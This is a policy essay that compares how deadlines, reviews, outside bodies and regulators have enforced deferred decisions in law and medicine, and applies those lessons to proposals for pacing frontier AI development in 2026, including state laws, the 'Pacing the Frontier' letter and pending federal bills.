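An expiry date also helps whoever benefits from inaction. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. A six-month pause in AI training would also expire by default, even if nobody had learned anything. If developers needed a permit that lapsed every year, they would have to present evidence to renew it. American developers currently need no permit to train a model.

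Momentum can also keep a policy going past its expiry date. Congress set its 2001 tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010. By then taxpayers were used to them, so Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent.

### Mandatory reviews

A review is easier to agree on than an expiry date, because the rule survives even if nobody carries out the review. The department responsible can therefore skip the review, which saves it work, and still keep the rule. Since 2015, British ministers who regulate business have normally had to promise to review each regulation, usually within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of these reviews, has estimated that departments complete well under half of those that fall due.

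American air pollution law has a better enforcement mechanism. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its national limits every five years, and citizens can sue if it doesn't. The agency set limits for airborne particles in 1987 and had not finished its next review by 1992. The American Lung Association sued, a judge set a timetable, and in 1997 the agency issued its first limits for the finest particles. The review came five years late, but it might have come much later without the lawsuit.

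Outsiders cannot force an AI company to conduct this kind of review under its own scaling policy. If Anthropic failed to publish one of the Risk Reports it promises every three to six months, readers would notice but could only complain.

### Blanks in constitutions

People who write constitutions often leave a question to a later legislature, typically by saying that it will be settled "by law". Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg examined these clauses in *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011). Drafters use them because they can't agree, or because they know too little and don't want to entrench a mistake. The risk is that the legislature never passes the law. Iraq's 2005 constitution required a referendum by the end of 2007 on the status of Kirkuk, an oil-rich city that Kurds and Arabs both claim, but Iraq has never held it.

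South Africa's constitution postponed some decisions but set a deadline for them and a penalty for missing it. When it took effect on 4 February 1997, it gave Parliament three years to pass laws on equality, access to information and fair administration. In the meantime, the rights to information and fair administration applied in narrower form. If Parliament missed the deadline, it would lose the clauses that let it write practical limits on those two rights into the new laws. The president signed all three laws on 2 and 3 February 2000, a day or two before the deadline.

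Kenya's 2010 constitution sets a much harsher penalty. If Parliament fails to pass certain required laws even after a court order, the chief justice must advise the president to dissolve it. Parliament repeatedly failed to pass a law ensuring that no more than two-thirds of its members were of the same sex. In September 2020 the chief justice advised the president to dissolve Parliament, but the president ignored the advice, and Parliament sat until the scheduled election in 2022.

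The people who had to act did not want the South African default, but the country could have tolerated it. Kenya's default would have caused a political crisis, and its drafters relied on a president to start that crisis. Anthropic's old promise to pause had a similar weakness, because the company's own leaders would have had to impose a penalty that could badly damage it.

### Outside deciders

Congress has sometimes handed decisions to outsiders because it knew it would otherwise keep avoiding them. The Pentagon closed no major domestic military base for about a decade after 1977, because every base had defenders in Congress. In 1988, Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of closures that would take effect unless Congress rejected the entire list. Members could vote against the list to please their voters and still see it take effect. The Pentagon closed more than 350 installations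 in five rounds through 2005.

The same method failed for health spending. In 2010 Congress created a fifteen-member board to propose savings in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, whenever Medicare's costs grew too fast. The savings would take effect unless Congress acted. Cost growth stayed below the trigger for years, no president nominated any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. An outside body has to be in place before the dispute starts, because afterwards the people it would overrule can keep it from forming.

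AI evaluators mostly work by invitation. Anthropic has had outside evaluators inside the company since the autumn, but it decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. An institute needs the power to require access to a model before it can be the one to decide whether the model is safe.

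### Drugs approved on a promise

American drug regulation provides the best data on promises to gather evidence later. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that the drug is reasonably likely to help patients live longer or better. The maker can sell the drug at once but must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

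In September 2022 the inspector general of the health department reviewed the 278 approvals of this kind granted by the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date, and four were five to almost twelve years late. Between 2018 and 2021, public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

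About 13 percent of all 278 approvals had an overdue trial, a far better record than that of the British reviews. But the overdue cases matter disproportionately, because a company has the most reason to delay a trial when it expects the drug to fail. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of failing its trial. Once the drug is on sale, each year of delay is worth an average of $80 million to the company, because it keeps selling a drug it might otherwise have to withdraw. If the company has to start the trial before it can sell the drug, each year of delay costs it $200 million.

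Approval also changes patients' incentives, because few will risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, won early approval in 2011. Its maker recruited most of the women in the confirmatory trial outside the United States. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said "under way" generally means the company has begun enrolling patients and has a target date for finishing the trial. The 2022 law also requires companies to report progress every six months and lets the FDA withdraw a drug through a faster procedure.

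The FDA used the new power in March 2024, when it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron. The company said the only obstacle was its progress in enrolling patients in confirmatory trials. It is too early to know how much the law has reduced delays overall, since many trials take five years or more.

A prompt trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the result. In June 2023 the FDA gave early approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, with the confirmatory trial already running. The trial missed its main goal that October. Because of the law, officials had this evidence on time, but acting on it still meant saying no to desperate families. In 2024 a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers and widened the approval, citing improvements on secondary measures. The FDA narrowed it again in 2025, after two teenage patients had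 died of liver failure.

An AI rule based on drug regulation would require a company to build and partly test its safeguards before releasing a model, or before starting the next large training run. OpenAI's clause about Critical models somewhat resembles such a rule, but OpenAI imposes it on itself.

### Europe moves its dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set firm dates for compliance. Companies whose AI makes or influences sensitive decisions, such as those about hiring, credit or border control, would have to manage its risks, keep records and ensure human oversight from August 2026. Makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

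The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies could not comply properly yet. The technical standards for meeting the law had been due in April 2025 and were far behind. Many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce it. The Commission itself had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It also wanted to cut costs for European firms.

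More than 120 civil society groups had opposed the wider package of changes, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some of the practical reasons for the delay but worried about leaving people unprotected while AI spread quickly. The sixteen-month delay also means that more systems may never have to comply, because those already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

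The Commission's argument has some merit, since a company can't follow a standard nobody has written. But industry experts do much of the work in the committees that write the standards, so the firms that would bear the duties had some influence over when those duties began. The Act's drafters had also foreseen that the standards might be late and let the Commission issue its own specifications in that case, but the Commission still asked for more time.

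The Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after it declared the standards ready, with the new dates only as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to enforce because nobody has to certify readiness. Postponing the duties again would require another amendment, though the EU has already passed one in under nine months.

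### What state laws require of AI companies

The strongest US rules for frontier developers come from three states. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first American law to require outside safety audits, which will be annual from 2028. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes some of these provisions.

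None of these laws specifies what a company must do when a model becomes dangerous. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it will apply and how it decides on releases, but leaves those choices to the developer. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This enforcement is an improvement on a voluntary policy, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to advise promising less. A developer that finds its framework too strict can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

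Legislators have tried to go further. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in the 2025 RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it before the law took effect. Both states kept transparency rules but dropped the rules about what to do with a dangerous model.

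Audits will improve the evidence because an auditor can discover that a company skipped a promised test, which an outsider could not learn from reading the framework. But if the framework says only that senior leaders will weigh the risks, the auditor can confirm little more than that they met to discuss them.

The sponsors of these laws don't think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They called on the leading developers to immediately negotiate an agreement on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They wrote that such efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than legislation.

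### "Pacing the Frontier"

Deadlines and audits are of little use if nobody knows how to slow down when the time comes. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" as AI begins to automate AI research, but that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They also wrote that nobody yet has the technical means or the institutions to control the speed of the whole field. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

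The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause but wanted the ability to pause, with support from a third party. This is an example of option value. Building the tools for a slowdown requires little sacrifice compared with using them, and people who disagree about whether a slowdown will ever be necessary can still agree to build them.

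The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,300 a week later, when Gottheimer became one of the congressmen supporting it (*STATEMENT*, 2026). The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. They made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab, according to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

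In its endorsement, OpenAI said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had also used "at some point" in 2023, to postpone outside review, but this time it supported preparing for that point in advance.

#### The critics

Some critics thought the signatories had asked for too little. Nate Soares of MIRI commented on the letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reprints his comments. Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but compared the mild opening to engineers promising that a bridge will improve commutes when experts disagree about whether it will collapse. He would have asked for an option to "stop", a word that Mowshowitz thinks would have lost many signatures. Soares is probably right that the wording understates what many signatories fear. But a stronger letter with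 fewer signatures would have done less to show governments that the worry is common inside the companies.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected objections from people who doubted the signatories' motives or realism. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Some suspected large companies of using safety to keep smaller rivals out. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained that other labs' talk was full of doom and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

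Sinofsky's objection is partly valid against chief executives, who can slow their own companies a little without waiting for a treaty, as some had done by the end of the year. It is weaker against engineers, and against the letter's main point that one company's halt would not stop the others. Catalini's question is a reason to want tools for checking on China, which are part of what the signatories asked for.

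People had not agreed on what pacing means. The AI Futures Project, a research group, defined it as controlling when developers build AI above a stated level of ability. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group argued that limits on American companies alone would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and steal. Three months later, Leicht still wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He warned that if nobody works out good mechanisms now, politicians will adopt a flawed one in an emergency.

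Some of the technical groundwork exists. MIRI researchers have shown that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them. So an inspector could in principle rerun a small sample of a data centre's work to check that its chips did what the company declared. Such checks need much more work before governments could rely on them.

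#### What governments have done since

In June, President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. An official told reporters that they had finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Outsiders could therefore confirm that the framework existed, but they could not find out what would make the government object to a model.

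OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks celebrated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because that reference has no date, it is about as weak as a deferral can be. In early December, though, the White House set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

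There was little progress abroad. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call to slow down as fearmongering, White reports, although the head of China's state security ministry was warning around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party. The United States and China did set up a hotline for AI incidents that month, which could help in a crisis but doesn't let either country verify what the other is training.

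#### What companies have done since

In September OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic. The companies also asked for relief from antitrust law so they could coordinate. Hanley and Rao called that request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Holding every company to the same pace would preserve Anthropic's lead, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the terms.

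On 30 November Amodei announced a rule that bars Anthropic, for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, from using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

The waiting period has a clear trigger and applies whether or not people agree that a model is dangerous. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, but its embedded evaluators could check whether staff waited the 14 days. The company describes the rule as an experiment, and the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

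But the wait is very short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that its inadequacy nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. On that assumption, the rule would add at most 84 days. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that measure his company's rule falls far short, though his proposed law might just be enough. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

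Investors were apparently untroubled. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day.

#### Bills that would fix a response

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, which the state laws do not provide for, and none would override stronger state laws.

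| Bill | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the July signatories wanted. Its regulator could limit the growth of a model's abilities, or the computing power and other inputs behind it, and could require a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let the regulator forbid fully automated AI research. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before selling anything, as under the drug law of 2022.

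Amodei also wants any federal law to leave developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability could be enough on its own. A court can make a company pay after an accident, but that helps little if the accident is a catastrophe.

The draft SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, and would have to decide alone when to use that power until the rest of the law took effect.
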